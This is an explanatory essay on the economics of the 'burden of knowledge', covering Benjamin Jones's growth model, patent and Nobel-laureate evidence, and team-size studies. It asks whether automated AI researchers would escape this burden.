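# Would automated AI researchers escape the rising burden of knowledge?

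## What is the burden of knowledge, and why might AI escape it?

The burden of knowledge is how much a researcher must learn before they can add something new. It may grow as knowledge accumulates, because each discovery gives later researchers more to learn. Some economists think it helps explain why scientific and technical progress seems to need more and more people. AI companies are now trying to build systems that do AI research themselves, and these systems might learn very differently from graduate students. If the burden is part of what slows human research, it matters a good deal whether AI systems would face it too.

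### Climbing up the giants

In 1676 Isaac Newton wrote to Robert Hooke that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. Economists have usually taken this to mean that one discovery makes the next one possible. Benjamin Jones, now an economist at Northwestern University, drew a more pessimistic point from it in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005). He argued that anyone who wants to stand on the giants' shoulders "must first climb up their backs", so as knowledge accumulates, new researchers have more to learn before they can add to it. Other economists usually cite the version of the paper published in 2009.

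The argument rests on two observations that few people would dispute. Nobody is born at the research frontier, the edge of current knowledge in a field, where new contributions start, and that frontier moves. This creates a problem because knowledge can't be handed to the next generation as property can; each person has to learn it individually. Jones listed three limits on that learning: people absorb information slowly, they can hold only so much of it, and they die. All three are limits of the learner rather than of the knowledge, which could be stored in a library indefinitely.

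Researchers who have more to learn before they can contribute may respond by training for longer. But they produce little new work while training, so longer training leaves less of their career for research.

Researchers can also learn less of the field. Their breadth of expertise, the share of the field's knowledge that each has mastered, then shrinks. Jones called this the "death of the Renaissance Man" in his title. A specialist reaches the frontier in reasonable time but has fewer facts, theories and methods to combine into something new. Jones added that a narrower researcher may also be worse at judging which of her own ideas are worth pursuing. In a talk recorded as the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he quoted Einstein's 1932 lament that the individual investigator was confined to "a smaller and smaller section" of knowledge.

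Researchers who specialize narrowly need collaborators, so teams grow. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin, who knew how, took it on. Such a team can do what none of its members could do alone, but it takes up several people's working time on one person's idea, so output per researcher falls even when the project succeeds. The hours spent finding colleagues and explaining things to them reduce it further, though Jones's formal model leaves those hours out. In the San Francisco talk, he contrasted the Wright brothers, who built an aircraft as a pair, with the modern jet engine, which he said draws on some 30 PhD disciplines.

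### Two ways for research to get harder

Growth economists describe research with an ideas production function, an equation that relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of progress. In the standard version, which goes back to Paul Romer and Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones), researchers use the stock of existing ideas to produce new ones, which then join the stock. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. If a field doubles its number of researchers but advances no faster, its research productivity has halved.

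*What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) reports that US income per head grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973 but has grown by about 1.4% a year since 2000, although the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Ritter's reasons why ideas might be getting harder to find include the burden of knowledge and, separately, the picking of low-hanging fruit. Economists also call the latter fishing out, meaning that the easier ideas have gone, so the remaining ones are harder for anyone to find. Duplication can also waste research effort, when researchers working at the same time find the same things.

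A writer who joins a television soap opera in its fortieth year has to learn who married whom, who died and who came back before she can write an episode that fits. This burden of knowledge varies with the writer. A lifelong fan would hardly feel it, and someone who could absorb forty years of episodes overnight would not feel it at all. Fishing out means that fresh plots run short because the show has already used the secret twin, the amnesia and the interrupted wedding. That shortage is the same for every writer, however fast she learns. Duplication happens when two writers working apart hand in the same story and the show pays twice for one plot.

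Aggregate figures do not clearly separate the burden of knowledge from "fishing out", the depletion of easy ideas. Jones conceded that narrowing expertise and exhausted ideas could explain a fall in the size or frequency of innovations equally well, so he looked for evidence in the careers of individual inventors. Both problems slow human researchers down, but the distinction matters for AI because a much faster learner would escape the burden and still find the easy ideas gone.

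### Where the question about AI came from

Jones ended the 2005 paper with a gloomy forecast for long-run growth and "two kinds of escapes" from it. In one, the burden of knowledge remains, but new knowledge raises researchers' productivity enough to offset their longer training. He saw little sign of this in the twentieth century, when research effort rose rapidly but productivity growth stayed flat.

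The other escape is a scientific revolution, which might simplify a field so that students could skip much of what their teachers had to master. Jones also raised the possibility that people might learn to transfer knowledge faster. Faster transfer could in principle overcome the growth in the stock of knowledge, but he thought the rate of transfer "probably faces physiological limits".

The term "physiological" was reasonable for human students, but it doesn't obviously apply to software, which is why the discussion later turned to AI.

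AI first entered this literature as a tool for researchers. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) builds the burden into an ideas production function. If the world's stock of knowledge is *A* units, a single researcher has access to *A* raised to an exponent between 0 and 1. If the exponent is one half, she can draw on 100 units of a stock of 10,000, or 1%. When the stock grows to a million, she can draw on 1,000 units, but that is only 0.1% of the total. Software that finds the relevant papers for her raises the exponent. At 0.6, she would have access to almost 4,000 of the million units. Agrawal and his co-authors hoped that AI would also ease the fishing-out problem by predicting which untried combinations of ideas are worth a look. Their model still relied on a human researcher, though, and *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) also treats AI as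 a means of augmenting researchers and sets full automation aside.

The question is different for automated AI researchers, which are AI systems that can do the work of human AI researchers without human help. Such systems could set off a software-driven takeoff, in which better AI software does the research that improves AI software, and progress accelerates without the need for more chips. Whether this loop accelerates or peters out depends on how fast the AI researchers improve compared with how fast the remaining discoveries get harder. Nearly all the evidence on how fast discoveries get harder comes from human researchers, who had to learn existing knowledge before they could add to it.

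Charlie Harrison's December 2024 post, *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, is mostly about team sizes and reference lists in AI papers, which he reads as signs of a rising burden of knowledge in the field. Near the end, he suggests that this burden might affect forecasts. Some forecasting models let an AI system stand in for a human AI researcher. A rising burden presumably makes the human less productive, but Harrison argues that it "would not affect an AGI which could instantaneously read all relevant publications". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most intellectual work. A model that treats the two as interchangeable would therefore understate what the AI could do, and the error would grow with the burden.

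Harrison offered this argument tentatively, crediting it to Tom Houlden and warning that he might have misunderstood it. The argument works if two premises hold, but the post does not defend them. The first is that reading every publication amounts to mastering the field, at least well enough to add to it. The second is that the burden explains a good part of the decline in human research productivity. If fishing out explains most of the decline, relieving a researcher of the burden corrects the forecast only slightly.

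Jones himself has since moved some way towards this view. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage and may let it "overcome human creative limits". He told his San Francisco Fed audience that AI models "read everything" and that he expected human research teams to shrink, other things equal, as AI replaces some specialists.

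The economics writer Noah Smith gave the boldest version of this argument in *A golden age of science is coming* (October 2026). A human scientist takes decades to train and then more years to reach the frontier, he wrote, and "AI just annihilates this constraint". He argued that AI can absorb a whole literature very quickly and can show human scientists where the frontier is, which spares them part of the search. Smith allowed that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns, but that concession is about fishing out and is compatible with his claims about the burden.

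### Three possible answers

Smith may be right that the burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human bodies and lifetimes, which AI systems don't have. If so, forecasts that project the human slowdown onto AI systems are too pessimistic by however much the burden contributed to that slowdown.

AI systems may also escape the human form of the burden but face a different one. An AI agent can attend to only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context, and the literature of a field does not fit. *InsightPro* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, is designed to address this difficulty. It stores a field's recurring insights and unsolved problems as compact entries, each linked to its source papers, so that an agent can compare the entries first and check the details afterwards. But condensing knowledge can also leave out information that later proves valuable, as Mi,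 Xie and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, where they model an economy in which AI digests existing knowledge and people recombine the result. In their model, AI helps innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but faster AI progress can slow innovation when knowledge is between those extremes.

Much of what researchers know never reaches the literature. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) focuses mainly on this tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and do not write down. It describes scholars exploring from scratch because papers omit most of the intermediate experience behind a result. An AI system that had read the entire literature would still lack this knowledge. It might have to acquire it by running experiments, as people do, though perhaps much faster and with a better way of sharing the lessons.

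Even if AI escapes the burden, the escape might matter little. Fishing out might explain most of the slowdown, or progress might be limited by a bottleneck, a research task that holds back overall progress however well the other tasks go. Jones leans this way despite his remarks about reading everything. In his San Francisco Fed talk, he calculated that if AI performed half of all research tasks perfectly, instantly and for free, progress would only double under the kind of averaging he thinks describes science. He did expect the largest gains in work done entirely on a computer, such as developing machine-learning algorithms, so AI research may be a favourable case. But the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised constraints that more reading can't remove, including access to computing power and the "research taste"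 that separates a good idea from a mediocre one.

If developers can run hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers, their numbers might also outweigh any increase in difficulty, whether it comes from the burden of knowledge or from fishing out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes roughly this argument, and treats the fact that research gets harder as "perhaps only a minor friction". The argument covers only the thinking part of research, since artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

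## How does a growing stock of knowledge slow human innovators?

The growth-rate equation in Jones's model has separate terms for the burden of knowledge and for fishing out, the shortage of easy ideas. A reader can therefore remove the burden term, keep the fishing-out term, and calculate how much faster growth would be.

The model exists in two versions. Jones's 2005 working paper sets out the theory, derives six predictions and tests them on patents. The 2009 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* starts from six facts about inventors and then offers a model in which all six can occur together. The article also changes the setting slightly. Innovators there choose a specialty within an area of application such as airplanes or drugs, as shown on a page reproduced in Acemoglu's MIT lecture slides, *Modeling Creativity and Technological Leadership* (2016). The equations and figures below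 come from the 2005 version. Because the same six results are tests in one version and starting points in the other, it is probably safer to treat the model as a good summary of them than as a theory that passed six independent tests.

### The circle

We can picture all knowledge as a circle, with related subjects next to each other. A researcher's expertise is an arc of that circle, and her breadth, *b*, is the fraction of the circle it covers. Depth, *D*, is how much she must learn at any point on the circle to reach the research frontier, so she learns *b* times *D* in total.

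Depth grows as technology advances:

D = X^δ

Here *X* is the economy's productivity, which also stands for the state of knowledge. The exponent δ (delta) is the percentage by which depth rises when *X* rises by 1%. If δ is 2, doubling *X* makes every subject four times as deep.

Learning costs something:

E = (bD)^ε

*E* is the cost of an education, and ε (epsilon) sets how steeply that cost rises with the amount learned. Learning twice as much costs twice as much if ε is 1, and four times as much if ε is 2. In the main model this cost is money or effort. Only an extension in the appendix includes time spent in training.

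Each person chooses a career once, at birth. She can become a production worker and earn a wage, or an innovator, in which case she also picks her place on the circle and her breadth. An innovator's output, meaning the amount by which she raises *X* in a year, is

X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

The term X^χ represents how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If χ (chi) is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, for instance by supplying better tools. If χ is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones harder because they have used up the easy ideas, an effect called fishing out.

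*L* is the number of innovators who share her specialty, and σ (sigma) is the strength of duplication among them. With σ at 0.2, doubling the number of people in the specialty reduces each person's output by about 13%.

The burden of knowledge lowers an innovator's output through the last term, b^β. The exponent β (beta) measures how much breadth matters to having ideas. With β at 0.5, an innovator who knows half as much of the circle produces 29% less. If β were zero, specializing would not make innovators any less inventive in this model.

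For the soap opera writer in the previous section, *D* is the forty years of episodes behind each character, *b* is the share of the cast whose history she knows, and a negative χ is the shortage of fresh plots.

An inventor needs colleagues when carrying out an idea takes knowledge from a wider arc than she has mastered. If an idea requires 30% of the circle, three people can cover it when each has mastered 10%, but it takes six when each has mastered only 5%. Jones also considered that people with narrower expertise may have narrower ideas, which would keep teams smaller. Teams still grow in that case, as long as the breadth of people's ideas shrinks more slowly than their expertise.

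### Why breadth shrinks

An innovator widens her expertise until a little more breadth would cost as much as it earned. If 1% more breadth always adds β% to her lifetime research income and ε% to her education costs, her best choice is to spend a fixed share of that income, β/ε, on education.

Incomes grow at the same rate as the economy, *g*. If education takes a fixed share of income, spending on education must also grow at *g*. The cost formula gives a second expression for the same growth rate. *E* grows at ε times the growth rate of the amount learned, and the amount learned grows at the growth rate of breadth, *g_b*, plus the growth rate of depth, which is δg. So

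g = ε(g_b + δg)

and rearranging gives

g_b = −(δ − 1/ε)g

When incomes rise by 1%, people spend 1% more on education and gain 1/ε% more knowledge, while the circle becomes δ% deeper. If δ is larger than 1/ε, each new generation masters a smaller arc. If δ is smaller, expertise gets broader even though the frontier keeps moving away. For example, with ε at 1 and δ at 0.8, a 1% rise in income brings 1% more knowledge while the circle deepens by only 0.8%, so breadth grows by 0.2%.

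Knowledge can therefore accumulate indefinitely without narrowing anyone's expertise, as long as it doesn't accumulate faster than people's ability to pay for learning it. *Human Capital and Innovation*, a set of lecture slides by Jones (2022), simplifies this condition by setting ε to 1, so that expertise narrows only if depth grows faster than the economy.

In this model, innovators in a richer economy have more to gain from learning, so education rises whether or not the burden of knowledge does. Longer training alone is therefore weak evidence of a rising burden. Longer training combined with narrower expertise is much stronger evidence, because people who specialize more narrowly would need less education if the frontier had not advanced.

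The model's least intuitive result is that people train equally long in every field, even though there is more to learn about designing drugs than about designing toys. Jones gave each field its own circle with its own depth. If one field offers better lifetime incomes, people enter it, and the crowding lowers incomes there until all fields pay the same. Education is a fixed share of income, so equal incomes mean equal education. A field that is twice as deep therefore has experts who are half as broad, and it has larger teams.

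This argument assumes that people are free to choose their field and that the percentages in the formulas stay constant. In practice, medical licensing or a shortage of laboratory places could break the link, even if the burden were real.

### From breadth to growth

The economy's yearly progress is the average innovator's output multiplied by the number of innovators. Dividing that by *X* gives the growth rate. Growth is steady only if yearly progress grows as fast as *X*, at rate *g*.

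The number of innovators grows with the population, at a rate *n*. Innovators spread themselves evenly around the circle to avoid duplicating one another, so the number in each specialty also grows at *n*. The growth rate of one innovator's output follows from the three terms in the formula above: χg from the state of knowledge, −σn from crowding and βg_b from breadth. Adding the growth in the number of innovators gives

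g = χg − σn + βg_b + n

Substituting the expression for *g_b* and collecting the terms in *g* gives Jones's result:

g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

The numerator is population growth, reduced by duplication. Steady growth would stop if the number of researchers stopped growing, which will matter for AI systems because their number doesn't depend on births. Two forces make research harder, and each lowers the growth rate by enlarging the denominator. The first is fishing out, a negative χ, which makes 1 − χ larger. The second is the burden of knowledge, β(δ − 1/ε), which is the value of breadth multiplied by the speed at which breadth shrinks relative to growth.

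The formula works only if the denominator is positive. If it were zero, the model would behave like Paul Romer's original theory, in which a constant number of researchers can sustain steady growth. A rising burden of knowledge moves the economy away from that case, or lowers growth if the economy is already away from it.

In the 2022 lecture, Jones connected this formula to the standard ideas production function, in which a single exponent describes how existing ideas affect the production of new ones. With ε again set to 1, that exponent is χ − β(δ − 1). Estimates of it from aggregate data therefore combine two effects. Even if the world is rich in possible discoveries (a large χ), growth can still need more and more researchers, because each of them knows a smaller share of the ideas there are to combine.

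The formula leaves out the years people spend in training. In the appendix to the 2005 paper, Jones let training time depend on the logarithm of the amount learned. If that amount grows by a steady percentage, training lengthens by the same number of years every decade. This slows growth even if breadth doesn't change. A learner who needed no training years would avoid this slowdown as well as the one caused by narrowing.

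### A worked example

Let σ be 0.2, χ 0.3, β 0.5, δ 2 and ε 1, and let the population grow by 1% a year. These values are illustrative, not estimates, and make the arithmetic easy. Taken literally, they imply that inventors spend half of their lifetime research income (β/ε) on education, which few do.

The formula's numerator is 0.8 × 1%, or 0.8%. Its denominator is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 1.2. *X* therefore grows 0.67% a year and doubles in about 104 years.

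During those 104 years, the circle becomes four times as deep. Innovators become twice as rich, which lets them learn twice as much. Their breadth therefore halves.

An innovator at the end of the period produces 23% more because knowledge is more advanced, but 19% less because there are 2.8 times as many innovators and more of them duplicate her work. With these values the two effects cancel out, leaving only the effect of the burden of knowledge. Her expertise is narrower, so she adds 29% less to *X* each year than her predecessor did. Growth continues at the same rate only because there are so many more innovators.

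If breadth had stayed constant, the burden term would drop out of the denominator, leaving 0.7, and growth would be 1.14% a year, about 70% faster. The table shows the same calculation with easy ideas running out, and then with no burden.

| χ (fishing out if negative) | Burden term, β(δ − 1/ε) | Growth as things stand | Growth if breadth stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67% | 1.14% |
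| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% |

With χ at −0.5, escaping the same burden adds 0.13 percentage points to growth rather than 0.47, because subtracting 0.5 from a denominator of 2.0 changes the result less than subtracting it from 1.2. Anyone who expects a large gain from relieving the burden is therefore also assuming that easy ideas are not running out very fast.

The economies in the top and bottom rows grow at the same rate and have the same denominator, 1.2. An economist who saw only their growth and research effort could not tell them apart. Yet relieving the burden would add almost half a percentage point to annual growth in one and nothing in the other, so we can't tell from aggregate figures alone how much escaping the burden would be worth.

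Innovators who always knew 10% of the circle would meet the "constant breadth" condition just as well as innovators who knew all of it, because the steady growth rate depends on whether breadth is shrinking, not on how wide it is. A jump in breadth raises the level of output once, without changing the steady growth rate. With β at 0.5, an innovator who suddenly doubled her breadth would produce 41% more from then on.

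Jones noted that everybody would learn everything if the cost of learning rose no faster than the benefit of breadth, because nobody would ever have a reason to stop. He called this case less interesting and set it aside, which is reasonable for human inventors. But it is roughly the situation Harrison imagined for an AGI that could read every relevant publication at once.

### Two million patents

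Nobody can measure the depth of knowledge directly, so Jones measured team size and specialization, using 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999 that name their inventors. He measured team size by counting the inventors on each patent. To measure specialization, he checked whether an inventor's next patent fell into a different one of the patent office's 414 technology classes from the last.

He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents in its citation tree. The tree includes the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on, until each branch reaches a patent from before 1975, whose own citations the database lacked. The database also had no birth dates, so he wrote a program that sent inventors' names and zip codes to a public website, AnyBirthday.com. The program found unique matches for 56,281 people. He used an inventor's age at first patent as a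 stand-in for length of education.

| Prediction | Result in the patent data |
|---|---|
| Education increases over time | Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade |
| Expertise narrows over time, if δ exceeds 1/ε | Solo inventors' chance of changing field between patents fell by about 6% a decade |
| Teams grow over time, if δ exceeds 1/ε | Inventors per patent rose by 17% a decade in the US and 14% overall |
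| Expertise is narrower where knowledge is deeper | Solo inventors with larger citation trees changed field less often |
| Teams are larger where knowledge is deeper | Patents with larger citation trees had more inventors |
| Education is the same in every field | Mean age at first patent was near 29 in most of 36 fields |

Jones's model predicts narrower expertise and larger teams only if δ is above 1/ε. If expertise had broadened and teams had shrunk, Jones could have concluded that δ was below 1/ε and kept the model. A mismatch, such as narrower experts working in smaller teams, would have counted against it. The two trends therefore provide some support for the model because they move together, and their direction is evidence that the burden is rising.

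The growth in team size is the best-supported result. The average patent had 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 at the end of the period. Teams grew in all 36 technology fields and for every type of patent owner, from companies to governments, though only about half as fast for foreign patents as for American ones. Average team size ranged from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

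Jones found that bigger teams cited slightly fewer patents, so a tendency to cite more does not explain the link between team size and citation trees. But teams can also grow for reasons unrelated to the burden of knowledge, such as cheaper communication or a change in who gets named on a patent. Jones accepted that each trend might have another explanation, and he based his argument on how well the trends fit together.

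### The inventors with birthdays

The age evidence is weaker than a sample of 56,281 people suggests. Jones had no inventors' names for patents from before 1975, so an inventor's first patent in the data might not be their actual first. He therefore kept only the 6,541 inventors who first appeared in 1985 or later, when they were between 25 and 35. Among them, the average age rose by roughly a year over the whole period. The trend is statistically clear overall and appears in 29 of the 36 fields, but it is significant in only 12 of them. Calendar year accounts for less than 1% of the variation in age between inventors.

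How inventors got into the sample is a larger concern. The records included a zip code almost only when the inventor still owned the patent at the time it was granted, and most inventors have signed their rights over to an employer by then. To enter the age sample, a person therefore generally had to have patented something independently at least once. The sample could easily be missing career employees of corporate laboratories, who may well have trained the longest.

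The website then matched only a quarter of the inventors who had zip codes. Jones thought its records came mainly from state motor vehicle departments, whose rules on disclosure varied. In the end he had ages for 7.5% of US inventors.

He acknowledged this and checked it where he could. About two thirds of the matched inventors' other patents belonged to organizations, close to the American average, so these people were not all lone tinkerers. The age trend also remained after he adjusted for field, ownership and team size. These checks make it less likely that the trend is an accident of the sample, but they don't establish whether people who never patented independently showed the same trend.

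The finding that inventors start at about 29 in almost every field warrants more caution, because the figure depends heavily on which ages Jones included. He compared only people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33, so no field's average could fall outside that range. When he changed the range to 25 to 35, the overall average rose from 29.3 to 31.0.

The similarity between fields is more informative. Inventors first patented at an average age of 29.7 in nuclear and X-ray technology and 29.1 in furniture, even though the two fields presumably require very different amounts of learning. But the window also shrinks the differences between fields. If most people in some field first patented at 38, the sample would include only those who started early, and the field's average would look much like the others. Some of the averages are also based on a few dozen people.

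Jones also compared patents with larger and smaller citation trees. A tree one standard deviation larger than average was associated with inventors being at most 0.1 years older at first patent, and the link disappeared in some versions of the analysis. This is what the model requires, though the test used the same kind of age window and a noisy measure of depth.

Physics during the quantum revolution fits poorly with the prediction of equal training across fields. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, reported joint work with Bruce Weinberg on Nobel laureates. Physicists' ages at PhD and at their prize-winning work fell while quantum mechanics was replacing older theory, then rose again once it was established. In the other fields, both ages rose throughout. This pattern fits the basic idea of a burden of knowledge well, since a revolution leaves newcomers with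 less to learn. In the formal model, however, training in physics should not have diverged from training in other fields. Perhaps people move between fields too slowly to equalize training within a generation.

### Who changes fields?

Jones's measure of specialization has a different problem, because technology classes are assigned to patents rather than to inventors. A chemist who joins a team that patents a medical device appears to have changed fields, though she may still be doing only chemistry. Jones therefore limited the measure to inventors who patented alone.

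He also had to limit the analysis to pairs of patents whose applications came within three years of each other, which restricted the trend to 1975–1993. People are more likely to change fields after a long gap between patents, and long gaps can't appear near the end of a database that stops in 1999. Without the limit, inventors would seem to become more specialized merely because the database ends.

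Within this group, inventors changed technology class a little over half the time, and the proportion fell by about a third of a percentage point a year. The decline appears in 34 of the 36 fields and is statistically significant in 20. It is roughly 6% a decade whether technologies are divided into 414, 36 or 6 classes, so it doesn't depend on how the patent office defines its classes.

But solo inventors are an increasingly unusual group. By 2005, more than 60% of patents had several inventors. If the broadest people were the first to move into teams, those who still worked alone would look narrower on average even if no individual had become narrower. The trend in team patents doesn't settle whether individuals narrowed. Jones reported in 2010 that inventors working in teams changed fields just as often in the early 1990s as in the 1970s. He took this to mean that teams make up for the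 breadth that individuals have lost. That is plausible, and the theory predicts it, but the rate would also have stayed flat if inventors in teams had not narrowed at all.

An inventor may stay in semiconductors because she knows nothing else, or because the field is full of promising ideas. Jones raised this problem himself about the comparison between patents with large and small citation trees. His trees stop at patents from before 1975, so they capture mainly recent work, and a large tree can be a sign of recent success as well as of accumulated depth. He therefore put less weight on that result than on the others.

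### What narrower expertise costs

Jones found no clear trend in the time between an inventor's patents, but later patents listed more inventors, so the number of patents per inventor fell. He suggested that this could explain the drop of about 50% in patents per US research worker since 1975, and he described the growth in team size as roughly large enough to do so. That seems to overstate the effect, because on his own US trend teams grew by about half over the period, which would reduce patents per inventor by only about a third.

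In the growth formula, the loss comes from innovators with narrower knowledge having fewer or less valuable ideas, and its size depends on β. Patents per inventor don't measure this loss, because team size doesn't appear in the formula. Jones's patent data are evidence that breadth was shrinking, but they don't provide an estimate of β. Suppose, very roughly, that the 6% decline in field changes means a 6% decline in breadth every decade. With β at 0.5, each innovator's output would then fall by about 3% a decade. With β at 0.1, it would fall by only 0.6%, and inventors would look just as specialized in the patent records.

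## Is the burden rising in science and in AI research?

Jones's patent data suggest that inventors were specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams by the end of the twentieth century. But most research never leads to a patent, and AI researchers mainly write papers. Evidence from science supports part of Jones's account. Teams have grown almost everywhere researchers have looked, and leading scientists do their best work later than they used to. It is much less clear whether individual scientists are specializing more narrowly.

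### A later start

Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their most important work. The laureates won in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics, and the inventors were listed in almanacs of the history of technology. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Einstein and Paul Dirac both made major contributions at 26, but only 7% of the sample had made theirs by that age.

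Some of this rise might come from an aging population rather than from the burden of knowledge. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old are equally likely to make a great discovery. If there are two 30-year-olds for every 50-year-old, the average discoverer is just under 37. If the two groups become equal in size, the average rises to 40, even though people of both ages are still equally likely to make a discovery.

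Jones first compared the innovators with athletes. The ages at which people broke track and field records or won baseball's Most Valuable Player award showed no upward trend. As he acknowledged, this is only a rough check. Nobody over 40 had won that award or broken a record, so an ageing population would hardly affect the athletes' average.

Jones therefore also built a statistical model, in which the chance that a discovery comes from people of a certain age depends on how many such people there are and on their average "innovation potential". That potential is the chance that they have finished training, multiplied by how productive they are once trained. Because Jones had separate data on the age of the population, he could estimate how much of the trend came from careers starting later. He found that great innovators became active at about 23 at the start of the century and about 31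 at the end, and that they did not make up for the late start by producing more after middle age. Counting only the years up to age 60, their active careers shrank from about 37 years to 29.

A rising age at PhD accounts for part of this delay. Students may have more to learn, or universities may have added hurdles as more people competed for jobs. Some critics of the burden-of-knowledge explanation blame academic institutions for all of these trends. They argue that cautious funders and a closed circle of reviewers favour an ageing group of insiders and reward safe, labour-intensive projects, which would also produce older researchers in larger teams. This explanation fits the inventors less well, since their ages rose about as much as the laureates' did, and presumably many of them never depended on a grant committee. It also doesn't explain why patent teams grew in companies as well as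 in universities.

Laureates are a tiny and unusual group, so evidence from ordinary researchers is also useful. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) studied mathematicians' first publications. This compares researchers at the same career stage, which matters because senior researchers may have more collaborators. According to Harrison, who later adapted their approach to AI, team size and the number of references increased in top mathematics articles. Brendel and Schweitzer then studied economists and found more of the pattern Jones had described. Economists were publishing their first articles at a later age, with more co-authors and longer reference lists, and were becoming less likely to change fields.

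### Why teams might grow anyway

Research teams have clearly grown. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) cites a 2007 study by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, which found that over the second half of the twentieth century team size increased in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 social science fields and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. *Scientific Teams and Institutional Collaborations*, by Adams, Black and colleagues, counts authors on 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities and finds that teams grew by 50% between 1981 and 1999.

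But teams in science, as in patenting, could have grown because communication got cheaper and customs changed about whom to name on a paper or patent, even if people don't need to learn more than they used to. Physicists also have to share particle accelerators because no one could afford their own. A researcher who needs a steady supply of publications to get tenure can reduce her risk by joining several projects.

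Mathematicians need little equipment, yet Wuchty and his co-authors found that the share of mathematics papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. Expensive machines can't explain much of that rise, though email and changing customs might.

### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

The ideal experiment would add a large amount of knowledge to some fields and none to others, then compare the growth of their research teams. The collapse of the Soviet Union came fairly close to this.

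Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but most could not travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals without official permission, and few foreign researchers read Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended and their work began to spread. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Then a Soviet mathematician told him that colleagues at home had done a lot of work on that kind of problem.

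The Soviet lead was much larger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues used a ranking of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras). Their sample contained 133,497 papers published between 1970 and 2010. They excluded all papers with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not account for the result.

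| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, so teams grew about 8% more in the subfields that received the most new knowledge. A regression that adjusts for year and subfield gives the same figure. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, so it is unlikely that an older trend was continuing. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), the published version, reports the same main finding.

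This comparison controls for anything that affected all of mathematics equally. Specialists in commutative algebra and Fourier analysis both got email, and they faced much the same funders, journals and hiring committees. A general decline in academic institutions would therefore have enlarged teams in both groups. To explain the extra 8%, the decline would have had to affect the Soviet-rich subfields more, starting around 1990.

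Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether mathematicians were using the new knowledge. In a sample of about 1,000 papers from leading journals, non-Soviet authors in Soviet-rich subfields increased their citations to Soviet journals by 0.4 per paper more than authors in Soviet-poor subfields did. Larger teams accounted for most of the increase.

Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialized. The number of subject categories in which they had published over the previous five years fell by 7% relative to other mathematicians. The fall was only about 1% when Agrawal and colleagues tracked the same individuals over time, but 6% among people five years into their careers. Newcomers therefore started out narrower, while established mathematicians hardly changed. This matches Jones's model, in which people choose their breadth once, at the start of their careers.

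The main rival explanation is competition for jobs. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1990. Borjas and Doran, the economists who devised the ranking of subfields, found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. More of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. Mathematicians under that pressure might well seek co-authors to spread their risk, even if they had nothing more to learn.

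To test this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew about 7% more than teams in the Soviet-poor ones. In the journals with the least international standing, where foreign competition should matter least, the difference was 10%. This makes competition a less likely explanation for the whole effect, but doesn't rule it out, because the job market for mathematicians is partly global.

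The result has other weaknesses. The main comparison uses only six subfields, and with so few, the usual corrections for events that affect an entire subfield can overstate certainty. The effect was 5% when the comparison group included all 30 other subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues used each subfield's exact position in the ranking, they could not distinguish the effect from zero, although that version held up in the Japanese journals. The gap took about eight years to become statistically significant, which is reasonable if the change came through new generations of students, but the delay also gave the subfields time to diverge for other reasons.

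If the 8% is right, it is about a quarter of the 33% growth in Soviet-rich teams. Agrawal and colleagues warned against reading much into this fraction. Knowledge was also accumulating in the ordinary way in both groups, which the comparison doesn't measure. But results that arrive suddenly may be harder to absorb than the same number arriving gradually. Mathematics also had the smallest teams of 12 fields in 1981, so the fraction could be lower in fields where expensive equipment drives much of the growth.

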